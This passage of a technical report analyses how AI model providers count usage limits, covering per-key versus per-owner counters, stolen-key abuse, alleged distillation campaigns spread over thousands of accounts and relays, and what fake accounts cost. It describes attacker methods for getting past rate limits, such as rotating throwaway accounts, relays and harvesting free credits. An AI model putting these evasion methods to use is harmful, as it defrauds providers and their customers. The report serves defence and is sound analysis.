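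A token bucket has the same weakness if every new key starts with a full bucket. With the earlier bucket, which holds 20 requests and refills at 2 a second, a program that creates one key a second could send 20 requests a second from the bursts alone, ten times the refill rate.

Counting by key also distorts the baseline. In the logs, a firm that replaces its key halfway through the month looks like two customers with half its traffic each, and a firm with ten keys for ten programs looks like ten small customers. A limit set at a percentile of this usage would probably be too low and would block honest customers who send everything through one key.

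### Counting by the accountable owner

The provider can avoid this by attaching the counter to the party that accepted the terms of service and pays the bill. The server keeps a list of keys and their owners, and a separate set of counters, one for each owner and window. For every request, it looks up the key's owner and adds to that owner's counter. Creating or deleting a key doesn't change the counters.

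If the shop has used 4,000 of its 6,560 requests when it replaces its key, the new key has 2,560 left for the day. While the old and new keys are both valid, they draw on the same bucket. The shop can therefore rotate keys as often as security requires without gaining requests.

A provider that also keeps counters for smaller units, such as projects, has to limit how many of these a customer can create. If each project has its own allowance L, and a customer may hold P projects and open c replacements during the day, the customer's daily total can reach

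(P + c) · L

With ten projects and two replacements, the total is 12 × 6,560 = 78,720 requests. If deleting a project immediately makes room for another, the number of replacements, c, is unlimited. The provider can keep c at zero by counting a deleted project toward the project limit until the longest window has ended. A customer on Google's developer forum, in *Project limits & api keys for vertex & gemini*, described reaching a limit of ten projects and having to justify a request for more.

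When requests are counted per owner, extra keys don't allow extra requests, but the number of keys still needs a limit. Each key is another secret that can leak, and a thief who gets into an account may create some for later use. A cap of 10 working keys and 20 new ones a month would let a customer replace every key twice a month. The provider can check these numbers against its logs, as it does for request limits.

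Counting requests by owner still fails if one party poses as several owners. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers register accounts automatically and switch between them to get around usage limits.

### When one team uses up the shared allowance

Sharing one limit across keys hurts honest customers when their own programs compete for it. Suppose a programmer at the shop makes a mistake that causes a test program to repeat the same request 100 times a second. It uses up the day's 6,560 requests in 66 seconds, and the assistant on the shop's website fails until midnight. If each key had its own counter, only the test program would stop. In *Multiple Apps with Separate API Keys Under One OpenAI Account*, a developer on OpenAI's forum asked whether separate keys would keep one app's spikes from throttling the other. The reply pointed to limits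 on projects.

Such sub-limits divide the allowance without enlarging it. The shop could give the website 4,000 requests a day, review sorting 2,000 and tests 500. These add up to 6,500, so no program can use up another's share, but the website can't use requests that review sorting leaves unused. If the shop raised the website's limit to 5,000 and review sorting's to 3,000, the faulty test would still stop at 500 and the other two programs would each have more room, but one could block the other on a day when both were busy.

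Providers differ in how finely customers can set their own limits. Anthropic's *Rate Limits API* lets a customer's software set and clear the limits of each workspace. A workspace without its own limit inherits the organisation's. Anthropic does not allow separate limits on the default workspace, so a firm that runs experiments there has to move them to another workspace to cap them separately. OpenAI offers hard spending limits for the organisation and for each project. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits*, the two limits produce different error codes, so a developer can see which limit stopped the program.

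### What providers' rules count

The table compares five companies' published rules and gives the month of each company's documentation. A month in brackets marks a detail from an older or newer page. Amazon's row covers API Gateway, which firms use to publish and limit their own APIs, some of which provide access to a model. Microsoft's row covers the models it sells through its Azure cloud, where a *subscription* is a billing unit within a firm's account.

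| Rules | Level | Unit | New allowance with a second key or project? | How limits rise | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Organisation and project | Requests, tokens, images, audio minutes; monthly spending | No, both share the organisation's | Automatically, with spending | Prevent misuse, give fair access, manage load |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Organisation, with optional workspace limits | Requests, input tokens and output tokens a minute; monthly spending | No, keys and workspaces share the organisation's | Automatically, with usage history (May 2026), or on request | Prevent fraud and abuse (May 2026) with little effect on common usage (September 2025) |
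| Google, Gemini API, July 2026 | Project | Requests a minute and a day, input tokens a minute; spending | Key: no. Project: yes, for requests and tokens | With total spending on Google's cloud (July 2025) | Fair use, protection from abuse, performance (May 2026) |
| AWS, API Gateway, July 2026 | API key within a usage plan | Requests | Key: yes | The API's owner sets them | Keep APIs from being overwhelmed (August 2026) |
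| Microsoft, Azure, March 2026 | Subscription, region and model | Tokens a minute, with requests in proportion | Key or project: no. Region or subscription: usually yes | On request, by form (May 2026) | Let customers divide capacity among their deployments |

Only API Gateway counts by key. AWS's *Maintain a usage plan for REST APIs in API Gateway* describes a console that shows the requests remaining for each key. A May 2024 copy of AWS's *Amazon API Gateway quotas and important notes* lists a limit of 10,000 keys per account and region, which at 6,560 requests a day each would come to 65.6 million a day. However, the firm that publishes the API issues these keys, so a customer gains extra requests only if the firm hands out several keys or lets customers create their own. When the firm replaces a customer's key, it can carry the count over by manually lowering the number of requests remaining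 on the new key.

API Gateway's limits are also approximate. AWS states that usage-plan limits "are not hard limits" and that clients can sometimes exceed them. It advises firms not to rely on them to control costs or block access, and suggests separate Amazon services for monitoring costs and filtering requests. In *Throttle requests to your REST APIs for better throughput in API Gateway*, AWS describes the limits as "targets rather than guaranteed request ceilings". A small overshoot matters little when an attack takes 15 days, but a firm that needs a strict cap, such as one on spending, has to keep its own counter.

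OpenAI and Anthropic come closest to owner-level counting. A person who belongs to two OpenAI organisations may still have different limits in each, since organisations can have different billing arrangements and usage tiers, according to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*. OpenAI also sets limits by model, so a customer could get a second allowance by switching to a similar model, but some model families share one limit.

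Google's and Microsoft's rules make it easier for a customer to have several allowances. A second Gemini project has its own allowance, so the cap on how many projects a customer can create also limits its total usage. On Azure, a customer with quota for the same model in five regions could use all five quotas. In 2026 Microsoft began to pool quota across a subscription's regions and resources, starting with two speech models, Realtime Translate and Realtime Whisper. Microsoft said the change was for consistency and predictability, but it also stops customers from multiplying their allowance by adding regions. Microsoft names the subscription as the highest level at which limits apply, so a firm with several subscriptions under one *tenant*, the account of the whole firm, has several allowances.

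Customers most often get a higher limit by spending more, and the spending need not be on models. In July 2025 Google counted everything a customer had paid for its cloud services towards the higher Gemini tiers, so a firm that had only rented storage could qualify. This is convenient for established customers, but it ties the limit to a firm's size rather than its model use. Customers who buy Claude through Amazon do not move up automatically. AWS tells them to ask their Anthropic account representative for the throughput they want.

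None of the five gives a formula for its numbers, and general security guidance doesn't provide one either. The OWASP Foundation, which publishes advice for software developers, included unrestricted resource consumption in its 2023 list of the ten main API security risks. It recommends capping how often a client can call an API in a set period, with stricter caps for some operations, and setting spending limits on outside services. It advises basing the size of the cap on the needs of the business. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, recommends limiting both the total number and the rate of each user's queries, but it also leaves the numbers to the provider.

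### When somebody else holds the key

A thief with a working key looks to the server like the customer who owns it, and gets that customer's allowance. Counting usage per owner stops the thief from getting more than that, but a large firm's allowance may be very high, such as the $200,000 a month on OpenAI's highest tier.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes a trade in such access, based on cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, at firms in finance, retail, technology and transport. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a day, and the largest bills reached about $1 million before the thieves lost access. Firms call in Mandiant for serious incidents, so typical thefts are probably smaller.

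Some thieves resell access through relays. One relay, Jet Night, offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. A thief who supplied Jet Night with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, and the victim's bill came to nearly $1 million, or about $2 a call.

Two other cases show how much the speed varies. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes a May 2026 intrusion that the security firm CrowdStrike investigated. The attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before throttling slowed them, and many seemed to come from a relay's customers. CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate* reports that Sysdig, another security firm, recorded over 85,000 requests to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, in one day in July 2024.

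| Case | Requests | Average rate | Time to reach 6,560 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, 11 July 2024 | over 85,000 in a day | 1 a second | under 2 hours |
| Supplier of Jet Night, 2026 | over 500,000 in under 8 hours | 17 a second | 6 minutes |
| CrowdStrike's case, May 2026 | nearly 200,000 in 2 minutes | 1,700 a second | 4 seconds |

A capacity limit of 100 requests a second would have slowed only the CrowdStrike case, and would still have let through 12,000 requests in the two minutes. It would not have affected the Jet Night supplier. The daily cap of 6,560 would have cut that theft to about 1% of its size and the bill to about $13,000. The comparison for the 2024 case assumes that all the requests passed through one account, although Sysdig may have counted several.

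A baseline for each account stops the theft earlier. At 17 requests a second, a thief would reach the personal limit of 600 from the earlier example in 35 seconds, after spending about $1,200. Even if the provider did not block the account automatically, 500,000 requests would be 2,500 times that customer's busiest day of 200, and no reviewer would mistake that for growth. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) cites a Google report of several incidents in which the victims had never switched on the model service and the thieves did so themselves. Those victims' baseline was zero, so the provider could have asked the owner to confirm the first request.

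Very large customers are harder to protect this way. An extra 500,000 requests would raise the daily traffic of a typical large client in the Alibaba sample by only 63%, well under a limit of three times its busiest day. Baselines for each project and key would make the jump easier to see, since the thief may be using a key that normally sends a few hundred requests. Per-key counters are therefore useful for detecting theft, even though the limit should apply to the owner.

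An alert on request volume also can't catch a thief who is only checking whether a key works, because the check takes one extra request. One group collected keys from public code and tested each by requesting a single token of output, and the victims' security tools did not detect these requests. The customer therefore has to find the leak and replace the key before the real use begins.

Thieves also try to increase the allowance they have stolen. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google's account of a group that tried to generate more keys in its victims' projects and quickly ran up over $100,000 in charges. Another thief used a "burn and rotate" strategy to get past rate limits, continuously creating and deleting short-lived service accounts (identities for programs). This can only work where at least some limits are counted per service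 account, so counting usage against the owner instead would have defeated it.

ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約* describes a case from a Google report of September 2026 in which an intruder used the victim's own account to apply for a larger quota of graphics processors. A thief could apply for a higher limit on model requests in the same way. A key that calls a model should therefore not be able to create keys or projects or change limits. Such thieves often held broader cloud credentials, so the provider also needs to confirm a large increase with the owner by another route, such as a phone call to a number already on file.

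Replacing the key cuts off the thief if the customer also deletes any keys the thief created. Help Net Security reports that Jet Night announced several outages, probably because victims revoked stolen keys. But if the new key inherits the old count, the thief may already have used up the day's allowance, leaving the shop's assistant offline until midnight. With a monthly cap, it could stay offline for weeks.

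The provider can restore the allowance once it has confirmed the theft, much as AWS lets an API's owner grant extra requests to one key. An attacker might report a false theft to get the same reset, so staff should check where the requests came from before approving each one. An account that reports a theft every week suggests that its owner is either very careless or collecting the model's answers.

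## Reported campaigns that spread requests over many accounts

Counting requests by account owner fails when one party poses as several. In 2026 Anthropic and the US government accused some Chinese companies of doing this with hundreds or thousands of accounts to train their own models on the answers.

These campaigns are alleged, and almost all the public evidence for them comes from the accusers. But for several of them, Anthropic has published both the number of requests and the number of accounts. Dividing requests by accounts gives the average load per account, and a per-customer limit restricts the load from each account.

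### Sixteen million exchanges through 24,000 accounts

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three laboratories of copying Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer), using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly used relays.

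The average account sent about 670 requests over the whole campaign, roughly a tenth of the 6,560 requests a day allowed by the usage-derived limit in the running example. Even the starting allowance for new accounts, 100 requests a day, would have let all 670 through in a week.

Some accounts must have sent far more than the average. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, according to Anthropic. If there were 500, they averaged about 6,800 requests each, ten times the overall average. Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted, so the daily rate is unclear.

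With a limit of 6,560 requests a day per account, 28 accounts could have collected 16 million answers in 90 days, so the limit would not have forced anyone to open 24,000. Anthropic's post suggests other reasons for the large number. A relay replaces each banned account with a new one and serves many customers at once. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts simultaneously and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

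The campaigns also adapted quickly. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting answers, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

### Larger campaigns and lighter accounts

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The largest, which it attributed to Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July. On the busiest day, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests, or about 860 each.

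Requests averaged about 1.64 million a day over the three months. If the number of accounts stayed near 3,500, each account sent an average of about 470 a day. The number probably varied, however, because Alibaba allegedly began with a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and moved to a second pool after Anthropic banned the first. With 5,000 accounts, the average would have been about 330 a day per account.

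Every request in this campaign contained the same prompt, which made Claude write out its reasoning before its answer. Shared text is stronger evidence of a common origin than request volume, but it isn't proof, because a legitimate company's app also sends the same instructions with every question.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed some of its own customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of about 56 per account, or about 6 a day. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

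Anthropic also reported the number of accounts for Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, and for Xiaomi, which makes phones and AI models. The table compares the daily averages with the 2,000 customers in the running example, whose median is 40 requests a day.

| Campaign, as Anthropic reported it | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day | Example customers who send more on a given day |
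|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 day | 860 | 2% |
| Alibaba, whole period | over 151 million | 3,500, if constant | 3 months | 470 | 5% |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | 280 | 10% |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 days | 13 | 77% |
| Moonshot's relayed requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | 6 | 90% |

The Zhipu figure covers only the company's work extracting and cleaning up Claude's reasoning. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to the company in the same ten days. If they all went through the 273 accounts, each account sent about 1,100 a day.

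Anthropic reported 12.1 million exchanges by DeepSeek over 14 days in July but did not say how many accounts were involved. The number of exchanges was about 80 times what Anthropic had attributed to DeepSeek in February.

### Which campaigns a usage-derived limit would have touched

All of the averages are far below 6,560 requests a day, and they are also below 1,310, the cap that stops 1% of the example's customers on any one day. Even on its busiest day, the average account attributed to Alibaba sent fewer requests than a developer who runs one coding agent for eight hours, which makes about 980 calls. An account in Moonshot's relay sent about as many as a person who asks Claude a few questions a day.

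A provider could set the limit lower, but that would mostly hurt honest customers. A cap of 430 requests a day would have halved Alibaba's traffic on the busiest day, if every account sent the same amount. It would also stop about 6% of the example's customers on any given day, and more of them over a month. Alibaba could have restored its volume by doubling the number of accounts. To restrict Moonshot's relay, the cap would have to be below 6 requests a day, which nine customers in ten exceed.

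The growing allowance for new accounts would have restricted some campaigns more. An account like Zhipu's could have sent only 1,300 requests in its first ten days instead of 2,820, so the campaign would have needed about twice as many accounts. If the provider had also banned accounts before they were a week old, no account would have sent more than 100 requests a day, and Alibaba's busiest day would have taken 30,000 accounts instead of 3,500. Xiaomi's and Moonshot's accounts would have stayed well under even this allowance.

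A few accounts may have been much busier than the average. If a tenth of Alibaba's 3,500 accounts had sent nine tenths of the requests on the busiest day, those 350 would have sent about 7,700 each and exceeded the limit of 6,560. Anthropic has not published how the requests were distributed across accounts. An operator who wants to avoid attention has good reason to spread the load evenly, and Anthropic saw signs of this in DeepSeek's earlier traffic, where accounts showed identical patterns and coordinated timing.

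A limit on output tokens might have caught accounts that a limit on requests would not. A typical call by a coding agent returns only 214 tokens, so a developer's 980 calls produce roughly 210,000 output tokens. Answers that include written-out reasoning are much longer. If the answers Alibaba received averaged 2,000 tokens (an assumption, since Anthropic gave no token counts), an account that sent 470 requests would receive 940,000 tokens, more than four times as many as the developer.

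Anthropic's limits may partly explain how many accounts the campaigns used. Its 2025 weekly limits allowed a subscriber roughly 5,000 to 10,000 agent calls a week, or about 700 to 1,400 a day. Alibaba's 860 a day falls within that range, which is consistent with the accounts being subscriptions close to their limit. But Anthropic did not say how many of the accounts were subscriptions and how many were API accounts.

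A volume limit has more effect on smaller campaigns. Google Threat Intelligence Group has reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, about the size of the attack in the running example. Under the cap of 6,560 a day, a single account would need about 15 days to send that many.

### Relays and resold transcripts

The server's limit applies to all of an account's traffic, whichever laboratory it serves. Relays mix several customers' traffic, so the accounts that carried Moonshot's 6 requests a day may have sent many more in total. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

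The September report includes a relay account that Anthropic investigated for a different reason. The account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. If that was 20,000 messages in five days, the account averaged 4,000 a day, which is under the limit of 6,560 but well above the caps that would apply to a new account.

Businesses also use this kind of relay for purposes other than copying Claude. Anthropic described a Chinese company that ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played many of the supposed members. The company generated about 2.36 million messages in two weeks through what Anthropic called a fleet of throwaway organisations. That is about 170,000 messages a day, which 26 accounts could send under the daily cap of 6,560 per account.

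Relays also produce training data without extra requests. According to Anthropic, some save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them, and SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, had bought such transcripts from data vendors. MiniMax allegedly set up its own relay through a shell company, offering only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic inferred that the relay's purpose was to collect exchanges for training.

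No limit on the buyer's account can prevent this, because the buyer may not have an account. The requests come from many people asking their own ordinary questions, and each person's use may be modest. A commentary on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, calls these logs "a wonderful by-product" of the relay trade. The provider can only act against the relay, by identifying its accounts or making the answers less useful for training.

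### The US government's accusations

In a memorandum to federal agencies on 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, blamed mostly Chinese actors for "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The memorandum refers to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

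A State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. Anthropic had accused the same three companies in February, and the number of accounts in the memorandum is similar to Anthropic's 24,000. These similarities could mean that the government relied on Anthropic's evidence, though it may have had its own.

The most detailed official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a joint advisory of 8 September 2026 from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (AA26-251A). It says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

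The agencies describe companies that buy premium subscriptions in bulk, share them among teams of developers and switch to another access route when a provider blocks one. The routes include the providers' own APIs, cloud companies and services that forward requests to many models. Each route has its own request counters, so a limit on one does not restrict what a company collects through the others.

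The advisory recommends three actions:

- detecting unusual prompts, accounts and networks, including new accounts that use their maximum at once and single accounts with the throughput of a large firm
- subtly changing the answers to suspected campaigns so that they are worth less for training
- sharing information among model providers, cloud companies and API resellers, since each sees only part of a campaign

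Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists more warning signs, such as nonstop use and coordinated behaviour across a pool of accounts. It also says the agencies want stronger checks on who opens an account. Security Affairs' *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* notes that any one sign might mean nothing on its own.

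That caution is justified, because honest Anthropic subscribers also ran Claude Code day and night in 2025, and a firm that launches a product may reach its maximum on the first day. A search for accounts with a large firm's throughput would also find few that send 860 requests a day. Usage that starts at the maximum is a more promising sign of a campaign, and an allowance that grows with the account's age limits such usage without anyone having to judge the customer's motives.

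Help Net Security reports that the agencies suggest limiting the depth of a model's reasoning for suspected accounts, or moving them to a weaker model without telling them. As with Caliber's noisy scores, an honest customer flagged by mistake might never learn why the answers had become worse. The intended targets may notice sooner, because the agencies say these targets test the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures.

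### Replies and doubts

The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters after Anthropic repeated its claims about the company in October. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the dispute has let the United States extend its domestic policy agenda into diplomacy.

CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that AI companies commonly distil other systems for legitimate purposes. Authors, artists and media organisations are also suing American developers over the data used to train their models. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global (2026) that US companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law gave them a clear basis for a claim. If so, no court has tested the companies' evidence.

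Anthropic has a commercial interest because it competes with the companies it accuses. It also supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and it cited the campaigns in its February post as an argument for those restrictions. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from network addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure, and that in some cases other firms had seen the same actors. It says the metadata led it to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence is much more specific than similar request volumes, but Anthropic did not publish the records behind it.

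The averages per account depend on how well Anthropic linked accounts to campaigns. Suppose a third of the 24,000 accounts in the February report carried only other customers' requests and Anthropic included them by mistake. The remaining 16,000 would then have sent 1,000 requests each instead of 670. If Anthropic instead found only half of a campaign's accounts and requests, the average would be right, but the campaign would be twice as large as reported. Neither error changes the comparison with the limit, because the average account would have reached 6,560 requests in a day only if fewer than 2,440 accounts had sent all 16 million requests in one day.

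Some details in the advisory don't fit together. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek took data from a list of models, including GPT-5, to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until that August. Later versions of V3 might account for some of the data, but GPT-5 would still have come out after the period the advisory gives. The list for Moonshot includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download, so Moonshot would not have needed an account to copy its answers.

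Nobody has shown publicly how much the accused companies' models gained. Anthropic says its own research found significant improvements in reasoning, coding and tool use from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and say that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data. Kratsios was more cautious, saying that the copies do not reproduce the originals' full capabilities but sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

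A model's gains may not grow in proportion to the number of answers it is trained on. In independent experiments by Liu and colleagues, a hundredfold increase in queries improved the copies little or not at all. That result may not apply to a company that trains a large model on millions of long answers, but it suggests that 151 million exchanges need not do ten times the damage of 15 million.

### Anthropic's countermeasures in October

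Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reported early evidence that these campaigns had collected about 90 to 99% less data. The Straits Times specified that they had extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. The claim therefore concerns Claude's reasoning, and a company that trains on the final answers may have lost much less.

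CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that Anthropic introduced a classifier that recognises attempts to extract reasoning, and banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes in under two hours. The company also prevents new accounts from editing the earlier context of a conversation and imposes stricter usage limits on accounts that keep trying. Since 24 September it has charged for some blocked requests.

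Here the content of the requests triggers the lower limit, which avoids the main weakness of a volume limit: Anthropic can restrict an account that sends six suspicious requests a day without restricting honest customers who send thousands. It works only on accounts whose requests the classifier recognises. The reported reduction also depends on detection, since the figures would not include a campaign that escaped it. Anthropic said that it had not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to evade the new defences, and that it expected evasion methods and defences to keep changing in response to each other.

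The company puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1% of legitimate requests. A false-block rate would instead count the customers affected. If each request had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly blocked, 63% of customers who sent 1,000 requests would have at least one blocked. In practice the errors probably fall mostly on certain kinds of work, so fewer customers would be affected, but they would be blocked repeatedly. One blocked request does far less harm than a cap that stops a customer until midnight, unless several blocks lead to a ban.

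Fast bans and low starting allowances work better together. If a new account can send 100 requests a day and the provider bans it on the first day, the account supplies at most 100 answers, and a campaign of 151 million answers would use up at least 1.5 million accounts. According to CNN Chile, Anthropic says that relay networks now control hundreds of thousands of accounts. A network of 300,000 accounts could supply at most 30 million answers before it ran out. It could continue only if replacing the accounts cost less than the answers were worth.

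## What an extra account costs, and what verification changes

How much money or effort a new account takes depends on how much proof the provider requires. With self-service issuance, where a program issues accounts and keys at sign-up without human approval, a working email address may be enough.

### Why an email address proves so little

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, studied networks of computers that belong to strangers. Such a network might store a file on five machines so that the file survives if one fails, but this helps only if five different parties own the machines. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as several. Douceur showed that such attacks are always possible without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, except under assumptions he considered unrealistic for a large system.

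He starts with what a computer can check for itself. It can set each newcomer a task, such as a puzzle that takes a minute of computation, and assume that one party cannot do the work of many. But the task has to be light enough for the weakest honest participant, so a party with 1,000 times that participant's resources can pass as 1,000 participants. The computer also has to test everybody at once, or one party can solve the puzzles one after another and present any number of identities. Asking accepted members to vouch for newcomers doesn't help either, because a party with enough false members can use them to vouch for more.

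A model provider is better placed than these networks because it runs the service alone and could act as the authority itself. It loses this advantage if it accepts an email address as proof of identity, since a working address only confirms that somebody reads the mailbox, and one person may have hundreds of mailboxes. Signing up is then an easy task that newcomers complete one at a time, so both of Douceur's objections to puzzles apply.

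Providers can also rely on other organizations to verify users. A phone check depends on telephone companies, and a card check depends on banks. Douceur warned that a system that depends on outsiders can lose its protection when they change something for unrelated reasons. His example was a proposed change to internet addresses that would have weakened a storage system that identified machines by their addresses. Telephone companies also sell numbers for their own reasons, and none has promised a model provider that each person will have only one.

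### From answers to accounts to money

By the earlier formula, an attacker who wants N answers in D days needs k = N / (L·D) accounts if each may send L requests a day. If the attacker in the running example wants 10 million answers in 30 days, 51 accounts are enough under the usage-derived limit of 6,560 requests a day. If new accounts are limited to 100 requests a day all month, the attacker needs about 3,333. Under the earlier schedule, in which the starting allowance doubles every week, each account can send 13,700 requests in the month, so the attacker needs 730.

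If an account costs c and an answer costs p, the whole attack costs

k·c + N·p

At the GPT-5.5 price mentioned earlier, $30 per million output tokens, an answer of 500 tokens costs 1.5 cents, so 10 million answers cost $150,000. The accounts cost as much as the answers when

c = L·D·p

The right-hand side is the list price of all the answers one account may collect. Over a month, it comes to $2,952 at 6,560 requests a day and $45 at 100 requests a day. Accounts that cost much less than this hardly affect the attacker's budget.

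When the provider bans accounts quickly, D in the last formula becomes the number of days an account survives, and the attacker has to buy replacements. The table shows the effect at $0.26 and $4.93 per account, the average prices of verifying a fake account by text message in the United States and Japan, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025).

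| Each account's use | Accounts needed | Cost at $0.26 | Cost at $4.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,560 a day for 30 days | 51 | $13 | $251 |
| 100 a day, doubling weekly, for 30 days | 730 | $190 | $3,600 |
| 100 a day for 30 days | 3,333 | $867 | $16,400 |
| 100 a day, banned after a week | 14,286 | $3,700 | $70,400 |
| 100 a day, banned after one day | 100,000 | $26,000 | $493,000 |

Replacing the American price with the Japanese one multiplies the cost of the accounts by 19. Low allowances and one-day bans multiply it by almost 2,000. Even with both, accounts at the American price add only 17% to the $150,000 that the answers cost.

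### What accounts sell for

The two prices come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks what vendors charge for text-message verifications on more than 500 platforms. The averages cover the year to July 2025. A verification cost $0.10 in Britain, $0.08 in Russia and $3.24 in Australia. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Australia and Japan to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification.

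COTSI's *Methodology* lists OpenAI and Amazon Web Services among the platforms for which vendors sell verifications. The national averages combine all platforms, so they only approximate the price at a model provider. They may also be too low, because some verifications fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's codes worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. If buyers also pay for failed codes, each working code costs $1.24 at the American average price and a 21% success rate.

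Other costs can make the figures too high. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, point out that one phone number can confirm several accounts. If a number costs K and confirms m accounts, and each account also needs e for everything that cannot be shared, the price per account is

c = K/m + e

Maleki and colleagues apply this to prices that Thomas and colleagues collected for Google accounts in 2013 and 2014. A single verification code cost 14 cents and a SIM card 14 to 42 cents. The other costs came to about half a cent per account, mostly for an email address. An honest person who needed one account would pay about 14.6 cents. Someone who used each SIM card for five accounts would pay between 3.4 and 9 cents per account, so an estimate that assumes one number per account would be 1.6 to 4.3 times the actual cost. Ready-made accounts sold for as little as 8.5 cents,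 which fits with sellers reusing numbers, although Maleki and colleagues say this does not prove that they did.

An account with a history costs far more. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) covers 38,000 accounts listed for sale, with a median price of $298 on Instagram and $755 on TikTok. In the Cambridge index, a fresh verification costs about 10 cents on both platforms. Followers explain much of the difference, but age also has value: 30% of the accounts dated from before 2020, which helped them evade detection. This matters for providers whose limits grow with an account's age, since an old API account with a limit of 6,560 a day has the same capacity as 65 new ones and may be worth buying.

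Stolen accounts are cheaper. According to *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023), thieves who broke into victims' computers resold the online accounts they found there for $1 to $30 each.

### Free credits and resale

Many providers give new customers free credit to try the models. If the credit is worth more than an account costs, the attacker gains by opening accounts. At 1.5 cents per answer, a $100 credit pays for about 6,700 answers, so 1,500 accounts would cover all 10 million. At 26 cents each, the accounts would cost $390, and the attacker would avoid the $150,000 bill. Even a $5 credit would be worth collecting, since the 30,000 accounts needed would cost $7,800.

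In August 2026 Okta, which sells login and sign-up software, described Poison Claude, a service that works this way. It sells access to Claude for cryptocurrency at 5 to 15% of the official price. Its operators advertise that they can charge so little because they use accounts with free credit, such as the $100 that Amazon gave new customers to spend on Bedrock and other AI services. A configuration mistake revealed that the service had 881 users.

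Its prices give a rough ceiling on what the operators pay for an account, assuming they make a profit and have no other source of accounts. At 5 to 15% of list price, a $100 credit brings in $5 to $15, or $10 to $30 with the extra $100 that Amazon offered to customers who completed certain activities. That ceiling is well above the price of a phone check but below the $45 at which accounts would cost as much as the answers under an allowance of 100 a day.

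A buyer who uses such a service doesn't need any accounts with the model's provider. Ten million answers would cost between $7,500 and $22,500 at Poison Claude's discounts, if it could supply that many. However, the answers may come from a cheaper, weaker model than the one advertised, which would make a copy trained on them weaker too. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines deceptive claims by unofficial resellers about which model they provide.

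Other figures on this market come from companies that have something to sell, and outsiders cannot check them:

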